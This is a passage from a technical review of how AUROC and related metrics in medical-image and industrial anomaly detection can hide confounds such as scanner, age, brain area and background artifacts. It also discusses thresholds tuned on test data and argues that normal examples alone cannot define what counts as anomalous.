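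*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (2022) used such a pairing. Its healthy people had a mean age of 45 years (standard deviation 17), and its BraTS patients had a mean age of 60 (standard deviation 13). If both sets of ages follow a normal distribution, a random patient is older than a random healthy person 76% of the time. Using age alone as the anomaly score, without the scan, would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.76. Brains change visibly with age, so a real detector could get a higher AUROC from this difference without responding to tumours.

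Heer and colleagues measured the effect of a scan's source directly. They trained an autoencoder on healthy CamCAN scans and compared its reconstruction errors on other CamCAN slices with those on BraTS slices. The errors were higher on BraTS slices and distinguished them from CamCAN slices with an AUROC of 0.92 when the BraTS slices contained tumours and 0.84 when they didn't. Matching the brightness distributions of the two collections, a common remedy, left the tumour-free figure almost unchanged at 0.85. As a control, they added artificial lesions to some CamCAN slices. The unaltered slices had an AUROC of 0.51, so the detector didn't rate new slices from the familiar source as anomalous.

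They also tried to tell the two causes apart by measuring how widely the error was spread, using the entropy of the error map. A lesion should concentrate the error in a small region, while a new scanner should spread it over the whole brain. However, entropy was worse than the plain error at detecting slices with tumours (0.65 against 0.72).

### "Healthy" slices from patients

Some studies avoid needing healthy scans from a second hospital by using patients' own slices without annotated lesions as healthy examples. Frotscher and colleagues object that such slices are hardly healthy. A large tumour can push aside tissue far beyond its outline, and a detector trained on these slices will treat the displacement as normal. For the same reason, part of the 0.84 above may reflect real effects of the disease and not the scanner.

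Slices with and without tumours also differ in their position in the brain, because tumours mostly appear in the large slices through the middle. In *MIRTO*, a study of how evaluation choices and alignment errors affect the ranking of detectors, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) scored each slice only by how much brain it contained. This score separated slices with tumours from slices without them at an AUROC of 0.884, while three current detectors reached 0.887 to 0.907 on the same slices. The detectors did carry information about the individual patient beyond brain area, but the AUROC alone barely shows it.

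### Separating the test set from the detector

A mixed-source test can give a misleading AUROC for a detector that works, and a detector can work badly on some groups even in a fair test. Bercea and colleagues separated the two problems using a collection of Alzheimer's scans that includes healthy people from every group. They trained an autoencoder only on healthy white women scanned on Siemens machines, then changed one factor at a time. They calculated two AUROCs for each group of patients, one against healthy people like those in the training set and one against healthy people from the patients' own group.

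| Patients | Patient scans | AUROC against training-type controls | AUROC against controls from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 131 | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| White women, Philips | 73 | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| White women, GE | 36 | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| White men, Siemens | 188 | 86.7% | 61.7% |
| Black women, Siemens | 16 | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Asian women, Siemens | 8 | 65.1% | 73.6% |

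The detector's errors were higher for men than for women, whether or not they were ill. It therefore appears to be excellent at finding Alzheimer's disease in men only when they are compared with healthy women rather than healthy men.

A simple model gives a rough size for this effect. Let the disease raise the average score by δ and the change of group raise it by b, and let scores within each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

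AUROC = Φ((δ + b) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With controls from the same group, b is zero. The two figures for men give δ ≈ 0.42σ and b ≈ 1.15σ, so being male raised the score nearly three times as much as having Alzheimer's disease did. In this model, a healthy man would score higher than a healthy woman in 79% of pairs.

The GE result is confounded in the opposite direction. GE patients scored too low compared with Siemens controls, but the detector worked as well as before once the controls also came from GE machines. On Philips scans the AUROC stayed low even with matched controls, which may reflect a weakness in the detector itself. That evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference from the Siemens result is ten points, with a standard error of about five. The groups of Black and Asian women are too small to conclude much from.

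Bercea and colleagues put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 64.8% for the original group to 38.4% for men with matched controls. Most of that fall comes from the smaller share of patients in the second test set (28%, down from 52%), because a random score gets an area equal to that share. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of patients, fell by only three points.

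The same confound occurs in photographs taken inside the gut. Bercea and colleagues cite an earlier study in which polyp detectors still performed excellently after the researchers removed the polyps from the error maps. They also cite brain detectors that recognised scans from unfamiliar sources almost perfectly using only background pixels. Anyone with lesion masks can repeat the first test by recalculating the AUROC with the masked pixels left out of the score. If the AUROC hardly changes, something other than the lesion is separating the two groups.

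### Thresholding bright pixels

Even when all scans come from one source, a detector may respond to something simpler than abnormal anatomy. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, tested whether brightness alone could locate lesions as well as learned detectors. They used FLAIR, an MRI setting that darkens the fluid in and around the brain so that many lesions appear bright.

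Their method requires no training. It spreads the brightness values of each brain evenly between 0 and 1 (histogram equalisation), marks every voxel above a threshold, and discards marked regions of fewer than 20 voxels. The table compares its Dice scores with those of the best learned method in each test.

| Test set | Part of the brain | Bright-pixel threshold | Best learned competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
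| Multiple sclerosis, Ljubljana | most slices | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| Multiple sclerosis, Johns Hopkins | most slices | 0.431 | 0.342 |
| Multiple sclerosis, Ljubljana | four middle slices | 0.613 | 0.465 |
| White matter lesions | four middle slices | 0.557 | 0.441 |
| Tumours (BraTS) | four middle slices | 0.738 | 0.759 |

The comparison method in the last three rows was a transformer that estimates how probable each part of the scan is. It performed slightly better on tumours but clearly worse on smaller lesions.

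Meissen and colleagues suspected that the autoencoders found lesions because the lesions were bright in the input, not because the models had learned normal anatomy. The best of these models produced reconstructions with very little texture. If a reconstruction is nearly the same grey c everywhere, the residual x − c ranks the voxels in nearly the same order as the input brightness x. Some of the methods also built in the assumption that lesions are bright by ignoring negative residuals.

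The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers didn't rerun the competing methods, because the training data were private. For the first two rows they copied published figures, mainly from Baur and colleagues, and they noticed that two papers gave very different results for the same models on the same data. The transformer's figures came from a different version of BraTS and different preprocessing. The researchers also chose the new method's threshold by trying 100 on the test images and keeping the best.

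Published baseline figures can be far too low. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 methods on seven medical datasets. Cai and colleagues also trained a plain autoencoder on two other collections that earlier papers had used. It reached an AUROC of 96.4% on retinal scans, where an earlier paper had reported 83.0% for an autoencoder. On gut images it reached 99.5%, while the best specialised method reached 99.6%. Cai and colleagues conclude that these two collections are too easy for comparing detectors. They don't say what makes them easy, so it would be worth repeating the masked-polyp test on the gut images.

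Thresholding also doesn't show whether a person is ill. After histogram equalisation, a voxel's value is roughly the share of the brain that is darker than it. A threshold of 0.98 therefore marks the brightest 2% of every brain, even a healthy one, except for small regions, which the method discards. The four test collections contained only patients, so the experiment measured how well brightness locates a lesion in someone known to have one.

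Many diseases don't appear as bright spots. *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on T1 scans, a different MRI setting, with 171 local abnormalities of many kinds. A denoising autoencoder that had done very well on tumours detected 90 of them and 31% of the enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The paper's own model detected 147 abnormalities and every enlarged ventricle. A comparison on FLAIR alone would have missed this difference. That model's internal codes still formed two clusters, one for each of two scanners, with normal and abnormal scans close together in each. Distance between codes would therefore be a poor anomaly score for this model, although its reconstructions were useful.

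### What changed in the 2026 comparison

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee repeated the test against brightness in 2026 with newer detectors and 312 BraTS patients. All four detectors learned from healthy T2 scans taken at two London hospitals. Three score the difference between a scan and a corrected version of it, and the fourth is AnomalyDINO. The brightness baseline was this time a z-score, (I − μ)/σ, where I is brightness and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over each patient's brain.

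To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each threshold so that all methods marked the same average volume of healthy tissue. At 20 cubic centimetres per patient, the three residual models beat T2 brightness by 0.44 to 0.46 Dice, while AnomalyDINO beat it by only 0.098. These margins imply that T2 brightness had a Dice score of about 0.08. Across volumes from 5 to 40 cubic centimetres, the residual models beat T2 brightness by 0.28 to 0.46.

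That result for brightness is far worse than in 2021, and the type of MRI scan probably explains much of the difference. Fluid is bright on T2 scans, so a brightness threshold marks the ventricles and the brain's surface along with the tumour. The 2021 test used FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from fluid, for both the baseline and its competitors.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also thresholded the patients' FLAIR scans, which the detectors never received as input. FLAIR brightness beat AnomalyDINO on every measure. It beat the residual models only on two measures of how well a score ranks voxels, and only when the researchers calculated them for each patient and then averaged. Its average voxel AUROC was 0.018 higher than that of REFLECT, the strongest of the three models, but its AUROC was 0.071 lower than REFLECT's when they pooled the voxels of all patients. It did not beat any residual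 model in Dice.

Pooling matters because a z-score depends on the size of the tumour. Suppose healthy tissue has an average brightness of 0, tumour tissue has an average of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A tumour that fills 1% of the brain gets an average z-score of 3.7. One that fills 15% raises the mean and standard deviation of the whole brain, so its average z-score is 2.0. A healthy voxel with a brightness of 2.5 in the first patient scores 2.3, more than the typical tumour voxel in the second. Tumour voxels still tend to score higher than healthy ones within each patient, but no single threshold suits both patients. This affects Dice with a common threshold but not an AUROC calculated within each patient, which may explain why FLAIR brightness did well on only one of the two metrics.

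The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The 2021 threshold beat other methods most clearly on multiple sclerosis and white matter lesions and narrowly lost to its strongest competitor on tumours, while the 2026 study tested only tumours. The newer detectors also remain weak on small lesions, with none finding more than 12 of 165. Neither study trained current detectors on FLAIR and compared them with thresholded FLAIR on small lesions, where a brightness threshold would be hardest to beat.

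### Scanner, age and sex effects in the 2025 benchmark

The 2025 benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues reduced some of these problems by testing on separate groups of healthy people as well as on patients. Its healthy training scans came from six scanners and from people aged 6 to 89. The patients had tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or other white matter lesions, and no method was best for every disease.

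The researchers chose one threshold per method using about 92 patient scans that covered all the diseases, then counted how many healthy voxels each method wrongly marked as anomalous in three collections of scans from healthy people. The false positive rate differed greatly between the collections. It was highest on scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data, and lowest on a collection that resembled the training scans. A threshold that suits one hospital may therefore cause far more false alarms in another.

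To isolate the effect of the scanner on lesion detection, researchers divided stroke patients into those scanned on machines from the training set and those scanned on unfamiliar machines, then compared patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Most reconstruction methods had lower Dice scores on unfamiliar machines when the lesions were large. The gap was narrower for small lesions because scores were low on every machine. Overall, lesion size affected the scores more than the scanner did.

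Most feature-based methods showed no significant loss. Their features come from networks trained on everyday photographs and respond largely to patterns across a neighbourhood. For example, a feature that measures the difference between two adjacent areas stays the same when a scanner makes the whole image brighter, while a pixel residual changes. Simple averaging gives a rough illustration of why these methods miss small lesions. Averaging over 16 by 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of 16, but also reduces a nine-pixel lesion with a contrast of 0.2 to a change of 0.007. Cai and colleagues add that the intermediate layers of a network lose shape and boundary details, and that the choice of layers favours lesions of particular sizes.

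This robustness is less impressive because some of these methods also detected lesions poorly on familiar scanners, so they had less accuracy to lose. Their false positive rates also varied considerably between the collections of healthy scans. One feature-based method, FAE, did lose accuracy on unfamiliar scanners. Frotscher and colleagues suspect this is because it compares detailed feature maps as if they were images, which makes it sensitive to scanner differences again.

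In a separate group of 725 healthy adults, every method marked more tissue as anomalous in older people. More than half of the training scans came from collections of children and young adults, so the detectors were trained on fewer old brains. Some of the marks may also be small real lesions, which are common in old age. Every method also marked a larger share of healthy tissue in men than in women. The Alzheimer's detector was trained only on women, but this training set included both sexes, so adding men to the training data doesn't necessarily remove the difference. Brain size doesn't obviously explain it either, because Bercea and colleagues found higher errors in men even when they compared men and women with similar brain volumes. The most accurate methods in the benchmark tended to have the smallest age and sex effects.

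*(Predictable) Performance Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) studies how the mix of patient groups in chest X-ray data leads to unequal performance between them, using two detectors and three large public collections. It also proposes a version of AUROC for subgroups, to reveal when a detector works badly for one group despite a good overall average.

The benchmark found that more healthy scans help only modestly, based on a test that varied the number of training scans. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 3%, or 92 scans, all but one of the methods they retrained kept nearly the same Dice score on T1 scans. This is little evidence about the effect of adding scanners or patient groups that the training set lacks.

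The source of the training data can change which detector looks best. In the study by Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, REFLECT scored 0.042 Dice below UCCD, another residual model, when both were trained on scans from the two London hospitals, but 0.100 above it when both were trained on a larger mixture of collections. The mixture also added T1 scans, while the test scans were all T2, so the reversal may be due to the change in MRI setting as much as to the change in hospitals or people scanned.

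## How detection metrics hide reliance on artifacts

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on which parts of the image produced them. Suppose a factory photographs rejected parts on a grey bench and sound parts on a white conveyor belt. A detector that measures only how dark the background is would have an AUROC of 1.0. Its AUROC would drop to 0.5 if the factory photographed the rejected parts on the belt as well.

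An anomaly score can come from the right part of an image for the wrong reason. If inspectors draw a ring of ink around each defect before photographing it, a detector may respond to the ink instead of the defect. Its AUROC would be perfect, and its heatmap would look about right.

AUROC also stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. For example, a detector with a threshold of 15.5 makes no mistakes on three good parts with scores of 12, 13 and 14 and four defective parts with scores of 16, 17, 18 and 19. If a new camera lowers every score by 3, the AUROC is still 1.0, but the detector misses three of the four defects, which now score 13, 14 and 15. If the camera instead raises every score by 3, the detector rejects two of the three good parts. The scores of D2Neighbors probably shifted downward when the resizing method changed.

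The threshold can cause trouble even when nothing about the camera changes. Deng used 150 normal images to set each threshold. On the LSM-2 images, a detector with DINOv2 features had an average AUROC of 0.974 over three splits of the normal images, and the AUROC varied by only about 0.006. The share of tiny defects that it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. (The AUROC also covers larger defects, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same images.)

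Detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can also differ in how much work they save. Baitieva and colleagues tested PatchCore and MMR on VAD, a dataset of real production defects, and found AUROCs of 88.0% and 87.6%. With the threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts, PatchCore passed 16.5% of the good parts and MMR passed 27.6%. In surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour (an hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames) at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset.

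### A misplaced anomaly map with a good slice score

A mistake Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee made while comparing brain tumour detectors shows how little some metrics depend on location. They read one diffusion model's anomaly maps with the axes in the wrong order and overlooked that the maps covered only part of each scan, so the maps did not line up with the tumours. The model's voxel AUROC, which compares tumour voxels with healthy ones, was 0.583 with the misaligned maps and 0.873 with the maps in the right position.

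The slice-level AUROC differed by only 0.112. This metric gives each slice the score of its highest voxel and compares slices with and without tumour. The paper's abstract describes this metric as "barely moving", which understates a difference of 0.112, but other cases in the paper are clearer. A similar mistake with REFLECT's maps lowered its voxel AUROC from 0.936 to 0.616 and left its slice-level AUROC at 0.915. When the researchers deliberately flipped or transposed UCCD's maps within each slice, its Dice score fell by between 0.34 and 0.50, while its slice-level AUROC changed by at most 0.012. Flipping AnomalyDINO's maps from front to back raised its slice-level AUROC by 0.181.

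A flip moves the highest voxel to another part of the slice but hardly changes its value. That value also would not show whether a detector was responding to the edge of the skull in tumour slices. Checking each patient's voxel AUROC exposed the alignment errors without extra labels. Under the wrong axis order, 24% of patients had a voxel AUROC below 0.5, meaning that the map tended to rank healthy tissue above the tumour.

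### Larger slices and higher maxima

Large slices tend to have higher maxima even if the anomaly map is pure noise. Suppose each voxel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding some high value, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n voxels exceeds it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 18% for a slice with 2,000 brain voxels and 78% for one with 15,000. Since most tumour slices are large, noise alone would rank many of them above the others. This helps explain how a score based only on brain area came close to the detectors' slice-level AUROCs.

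Covariate adjustment is meant to remove this advantage. It compares each tumour slice only with tumour-free slices from the same patient that have a similar brain area and position, and measures how often the tumour slice scores higher. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee applied it to the detectors and to the score based on brain area. That score contains no other information, so it should have got 0.5 if the adjustment worked. It got 0.668 when slices were matched to within 0.2 standard deviations, and 0.560 when they were matched much more closely.

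The adjustment failed because large tumour-free slices are rare in these patients. Even with the looser matching, only 59% of the tumour slices had a match. The adjusted scores of the three residual models, 0.73 to 0.77, therefore still partly reflect brain size.

A second test avoided the matching problem. The researchers replaced each patient's slice scores with those of 50 other patients with similar brain areas, but kept the patient's own tumour labels. The patients' own scores beat the borrowed ones by 0.23 to 0.27 for the residual models and by 0.12 for AnomalyDINO. The detectors had evidently responded to something specific to the patient, though not necessarily the tumour.

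### How much the evaluation decides

Researchers must also choose a threshold rule, a definition of a lesion and a way to average over patients, among other things. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee scored the same four detectors under 15,552 defensible combinations of such choices, with 2,592 for each metric. They calculated how much of the variation in each metric came from differences between the detectors.

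| Metric | Due to the detector | Due to evaluation choices |
|---|---|---|
| Slice-level AUROC | 97% | 3% |
| Voxel average precision | 96% | 4% |
| Voxel AUROC | 95% | 5% |
| Dice | 77% | 21% |
| Slice-level AUROC, adjusted for brain area | 72% | 27% |
| Lesions found | 14% | 66% |

The share of lesions found depends heavily on what counts as a lesion. REFLECT found 287 lesions, which is 61% of the 472 that are at least 50 cubic millimetres but 5% of all 5,473 separate fragments. When the three residual models were ranked by Dice, each came first in 26% to 39% of the combinations, while voxel AUROC always ranked them in the same order.

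AUROC is consistent partly because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A metric can also be consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Slice-level AUROC depends least on the evaluation choices, but it hardly changes when the map is flipped, and it is nearly as high when brain area alone is used as the score.

### Pixel AUROC and small defects

Pixel AUROC takes location into account, but normal pixels so outnumber defective ones that a large false response barely lowers the score. Suppose an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a defect of 1,000 pixels. A detector wrongly gives its highest scores to a five-pixel border along the image's edge, its next highest to the defect, and lower ones to everything else. The border has 19,900 pixels, only 2% of the normal ones, so the pixel AUROC is 98%. But a threshold just low enough to mark the whole defect also marks the border, so 95% of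 the marked pixels are normal.

Average precision reveals this problem because it measures the share of marked pixels that are defective. In a 2025 benchmark on MVTec AD, PatchCore had an image AUROC of 98.8%, a pixel AUROC of 98.3% and a pixel average precision of 59.9%. Another detector, DeSTSeg, had a lower pixel AUROC (92.0%) but a higher pixel average precision (71.1%), so which of the two looks better at locating defects depends on the metric.

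MVTec AD also contains few very small defects. *ReinAD* (Wang, Zhuo et al.) reports that defects cover less than 0.1% of the image in about 1% of MVTec AD samples, compared with 34% in MVTec AD 2 and 40% in the paper's own dataset from active production lines. A good result on MVTec AD is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds very small defects.

Cropping can remove a border artifact from the test images. Baitieva and colleagues warn that some evaluations keep only the centre of each image, which reduces false positives but would miss any defect near the edge. Cropping a square image from 256 to 224 pixels per side removes 23% of its area.

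### Region overlap and AUPIMO

Pixel AUROC gives a scratch of 10,000 pixels a hundred times the weight of one with 100. Per-region overlap instead calculates what share of each defect region the detector marks and averages these shares, so that every region counts equally. AUPRO is the area under the curve of this average against the false positive rate for pixels, up to a limit U:

AUPRO = (1/U) ∫₀ᵁ (average share of each region marked at false positive rate z) dz.

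The usual limit is 30%, which is lenient, since at that rate the detector marks nearly a third of all sound pixels.

Under such lenient limits, EfficientAD had a pixel AUROC of 98.7% and an AUPRO of 96.7% on the pills of MVTec AD, yet it gave a normal pill higher anomaly scores than a defective one (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024, *AUPIMO*). Equal weighting can also distort the score when the annotations are poor. Some masks in VisA contain stray single-pixel regions, and each counts as much as a real defect.

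Their alternative, AUPIMO, sets its thresholds using only normal images. At these thresholds, the detector marks on average between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the pixels in normal images. AUPIMO then measures how much of the defect the detector marks in each defective image. The table applies these metrics to the example with the false border, assuming that normal images have the same border response.

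| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixel AUROC | 98% |
| AUPRO, limit 30% | 93% |
| AUPRO, limit 5% | 60% |
| Average precision, defective images only | 2.4% |
| AUPIMO | 0% |

AUPIMO can also miss reliance on a border artifact. If the border response occurs only in the defective images, it doesn't affect the thresholds, and AUPIMO ignores defect-free pixels in those images. As long as the defect scores higher than anything in the good images, AUPIMO reaches 100%, even though the border has the highest scores. Such a border can also produce a misleading image AUROC.

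Separate scores for each image are useful because an average can hide complete failures. Bertoldo and colleagues found that several detectors scored 0% on some zipper images and 100% on others. None of the eight detectors they tested did reasonably well on all 27 product categories of MVTec AD and VisA.

Image and region metrics can move in opposite directions. *Reproducing INP-Former* reports results for two versions of the detector under an unusual lighting condition that MVTec AD 2 has only for vials. Image AUROC rose by 6.7 and 12.0 points, while AUPRO with a 5% limit fell by 8.9 and 13.2. This is only one product, but someone who looked only at image AUROC would have concluded that the new light helped.

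None of these location metrics shows whether the image's anomaly score came from the marked pixels.

### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Many papers choose the threshold that gives the best result on the labelled test images, which can completely hide a shift in scores. In the earlier example, the new camera lowered all the scores by 3. A researcher could then pick a new threshold of 12 and still report a perfect F1 score. The factory has no labelled defects from the new camera, so it would still be using the old threshold of 15.5.

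*The Threshold Paradox*, by Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, reports that Dinomaly, a recent detector, had an accuracy of 0.98 on MVTec AD with thresholds tuned on the test set and 0.79 with thresholds set from normal training images. It still caught nearly every defect with the thresholds set from training images, so the lost accuracy came from false alarms. If these figures pool all categories, it flagged about 360 of the 467 good test images as defective.

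Part of that gap probably comes from a poor choice of calibration images. Cools and colleagues found that Dinomaly and PatchCore give training images lower scores than new normal images. The effect is clearest in PatchCore, because its memory bank consists of patches from the training images. A threshold based on training-image scores will be too low for new images, so a fairer comparison would use normal images that the detector had not trained on.

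Their other experiments are stronger evidence against tuning on known defects. When they tuned the threshold for tiles without images of two related types of surface defect, it missed 28 of the 30 defects of those types. When they tuned one for screws using only 10% of the defective screws, it missed 58 of 119. They also found images labelled "good" that show obvious defects, such as a hazelnut with a cracked shell. Tuning on such labels may raise the threshold enough for the cracked nut to pass.

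Tuning thresholds on the test patients doesn't raise every detector's score equally. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee chose thresholds on 24 separate patients, allowing an average of 20 cubic centimetres of wrongly marked tissue. Tuning on the test patients instead raised Dice by 0.023 for the diffusion model with the misread maps, but by only 0.002 for UCCD. The diffusion model's original threshold had been too strict, wrongly marking only 12.9 of the permitted 20 cubic centimetres. UCCD's lead of 0.020 over that model disappeared when both marked the same volume of healthy tissue, so the lead came from the thresholds rather than better maps.

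### When a ranking is enough

AUROC is still worth using. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) reports it because the right threshold depends on how costly false alarms are, and developers have no labelled anomalies during training. The paper also reports a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, the range that matters most for continuous monitoring. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) uses AUROC because raw scores from different detectors aren't directly comparable.

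Some users need only the ranking of the scores, not a threshold. A radiologist may read the most unusual scans first, and an inspector may have time to check only the 50 most unusual parts each day. A shift that affects every score equally does not change the ranking.

An artifact can still put the wrong scans at the top of the queue, and no formula based on the scores can prevent that. AUROC is weak evidence mostly because the test groups are badly matched, and switching to another image-level metric wouldn't fix that.

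### What to report alongside AUROC

Five additional results would make reliance on artifacts much harder to overlook:

1. The share of the image's anomaly score that comes from inside the defect, together with a region metric. Deng's comparison with masks from other images shows how much of the overlap is due to chance.
2. False alarms and missed defects at a fixed threshold, before and after a change of camera, lighting or resizing method. The threshold should come from normal images that played no part in training.
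3. AUROC for defective and normal images from the same source, calculated separately for each scanner or camera.
4. The AUROC of simple baselines such as average brightness, brain area or the patient's age.
5. A background-only control, which tests whether the detector can separate the two groups after the defects are gone.

MVTec AD 2 is well suited to the second test because it includes defect-free validation images for setting the threshold and test images under different lighting. *SuperADD* (2026), a detector tested on this dataset, uses its F1 scores only to assess the results, not to choose thresholds automatically for each product.

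Showing that a detector has a low false alarm rate takes many normal images. If the threshold is the highest score among n normal images, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ. Deng calculates that an engineer needs 299 images to claim a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The claim applies only to the conditions under which those images were taken, so an engineer needs to measure the rate under new lighting separately. An average can also hide large errors. In the brain tumour comparison, REFLECT wrongly marked 8.6 cubic centimetres in the median patient but 604 in the worst.

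For the background-only control, the analyst covers the defect in each defective image and recalculates the AUROC. Each good image needs a cover of the same size in the same place, or the covers could distinguish the defective images from the good ones. With detectors such as PatchCore, the analyst should also leave the covered patches out of the score, because a grey cover may otherwise be the most unusual patch in every image. That would push the AUROC towards 0.5 and hide any difference between the backgrounds.

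If the AUROC is 0.97 on the full images and 0.90 on the backgrounds, the 0.97 is poor evidence that the detector responds to defects, because the backgrounds alone separate normal from defective images nearly as well. The detector may still respond to them, which the analyst can test by giving both groups new backgrounds from a common pool and checking whether the defects still raise the scores. Diaz-Bone and colleagues put the MVTec AD products on random textures and noticed false responses, especially in the corners of the images. In brain scans, displaced tissue around a tumour can also raise the background AUROC above 0.5.

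Small test sets limit what the control can show. If the backgrounds contain no information, the standard error of an AUROC from m defective and n good images is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)].

The wood category of MVTec AD has 60 defective and 19 good images, which gives a standard error of 0.077 for the AUROC at chance level. A background-only AUROC of up to about 0.65 could therefore be due to chance.

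## Why normal examples alone do not settle what is anomalous

Suppose every training photograph shows an undamaged part on a grey tray. One new photograph shows a scratched part on a grey tray, and another shows an undamaged part on a blue tray. Both differ from all the training photographs. A quality inspector wants an alarm only for the scratch, while a warehouse manager checking that goods travel on the right trays wants one only for the blue tray. The inspector and the manager could supply the same training photographs, so those photographs can't determine which rule a detector should follow.

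A million more photographs of sound parts on grey trays wouldn't help, because they would contain neither scratches nor blue trays. The detector's ranking of the two new photographs must come from something other than the data. A KDE on raw pixels, for instance, would give the blue tray a much higher anomaly score than the scratch because the tray changes more pixels.

### The hidden assumption about anomalies

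Ruff and colleagues formalize the problem as finding the smallest region that contains a given share of normal images, say 95%. The detector then rejects everything outside that region. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions would qualify if the region didn't have to be the smallest. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a detector could reject all values beyond ±1.96 or all values within 0.063 of the mean, and either rule would reject 5% of normal cases. Most people would choose the first rule because they expect anomalies to lie far from the mean, but the normal data contain no evidence for that.

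A reference distribution makes this expectation explicit. Let p(x) be the density of normal images and q(x) the assumed density of anomalies. The best ranking is then by the ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

If q is uniform, meaning that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, ranking by r is the same as ranking by low p. Ruff and colleagues note that the KDE and the one-class SVM implicitly make this assumption. It fits photographs poorly, because an image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like television static, not like a scratched part.

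The choice of q can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1 in 100 good parts has a scratch-like mark and, independently, 1 in 1,000 stands on a blue tray instead of a grey one. Under p alone, an unmarked part on a blue tray is about ten times as rare as a marked part on a grey tray. Now suppose 90% of defective parts have such a mark, but they stand on blue trays no more often than good parts do. The ratio q/p is then 90 for the marked part on grey and 0.1 for the unmarked part on blue.

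### How a change of units reverses the ranking

Even "uniform" has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the units. Density is probability per unit of x, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. For an invertible map z = f(x), the rule is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

In an invented example, x is the amount of light reaching one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x has density 2(1 − x) among normal images. Image files usually store a value close to the square root of the light, so let z = √x represent the stored value.

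| | Darker pixel | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Light x | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Density in x | 1.92 | 1.02 |
| Stored value z | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Density in z | 0.77 | 1.43 |

A detector rates the brighter pixel as more anomalous if it works with the light, and the darker pixel if it works with the stored values. Both detectors use the exact distribution, and converting between the light and the stored values loses no information. Converting to z = 2x − x² instead makes the density 1 everywhere, so it no longer ranks either pixel as more anomalous.

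Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can give data points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Better density models and more data alone therefore can't determine which points are anomalous.

These maps are worst cases, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with their inputs this way. But camera settings and downsampling also transform images, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies. The problem can arise even with ordinary pixel values. In one of their examples, about 1 pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are close to black. A viewer would call the white pixels anomalous. But they are spread over a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the black pixels are, so the two groups have equal density, and the density picks out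 a particular dark grey instead.

The ratio r does not depend on the units because changing them multiplies p and q by the same factor. If anomalies are uniform in light, r is 0.52 for the darker pixel and 0.98 for the brighter one, in either unit. But anomalies that are uniform in light are not uniform in stored values, so someone still has to choose which of the two to assume. The earlier correction for image complexity is a ratio of this kind, with q taken from a compression format.

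### How features and training supply a definition

Few designers write down a q, but their choice of features, distance and training procedure has the same effect. A detector that discards colour can't respond to the blue tray. Many methods also train a network to give altered copies of an image the same features. If the alterations include random colour changes, the blue tray no longer affects the score, but neither does a part painted the wrong colour. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) make the same point about mirror images. A network trained to ignore mirroring will miss an object that faces the wrong way.

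A pretrained network's features reflect its original task. Networks trained on ImageNet learned to distinguish kinds of object, and Reiss and colleagues found that these networks' features work far better for some anomalies than for others. They treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and all other values as anomalous, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest normal ones. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies. The table shows AUROCs for an unmodified ImageNet network.

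| What made an image anomalous | Distance to normal images | Classifier with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Different car model | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Car seen from a different height | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Different person | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Different facial expression | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Different beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% |

The classifier could recognise beard styles, so the features contained that information. But the distance also counted every other difference between two portraits, and the beard hardly affected the total.

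### When richer features make detection worse

Reiss and colleagues call such features over-expressive and explain the effect with a simple model. Each image has d independent attributes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among normal images, and the score is the sum of their squares. An anomaly shifts one attribute by Δ. This raises the average score by Δ², but normal scores have a standard deviation of √(2d). When d is large, the detector's advantage over guessing at a fixed false alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

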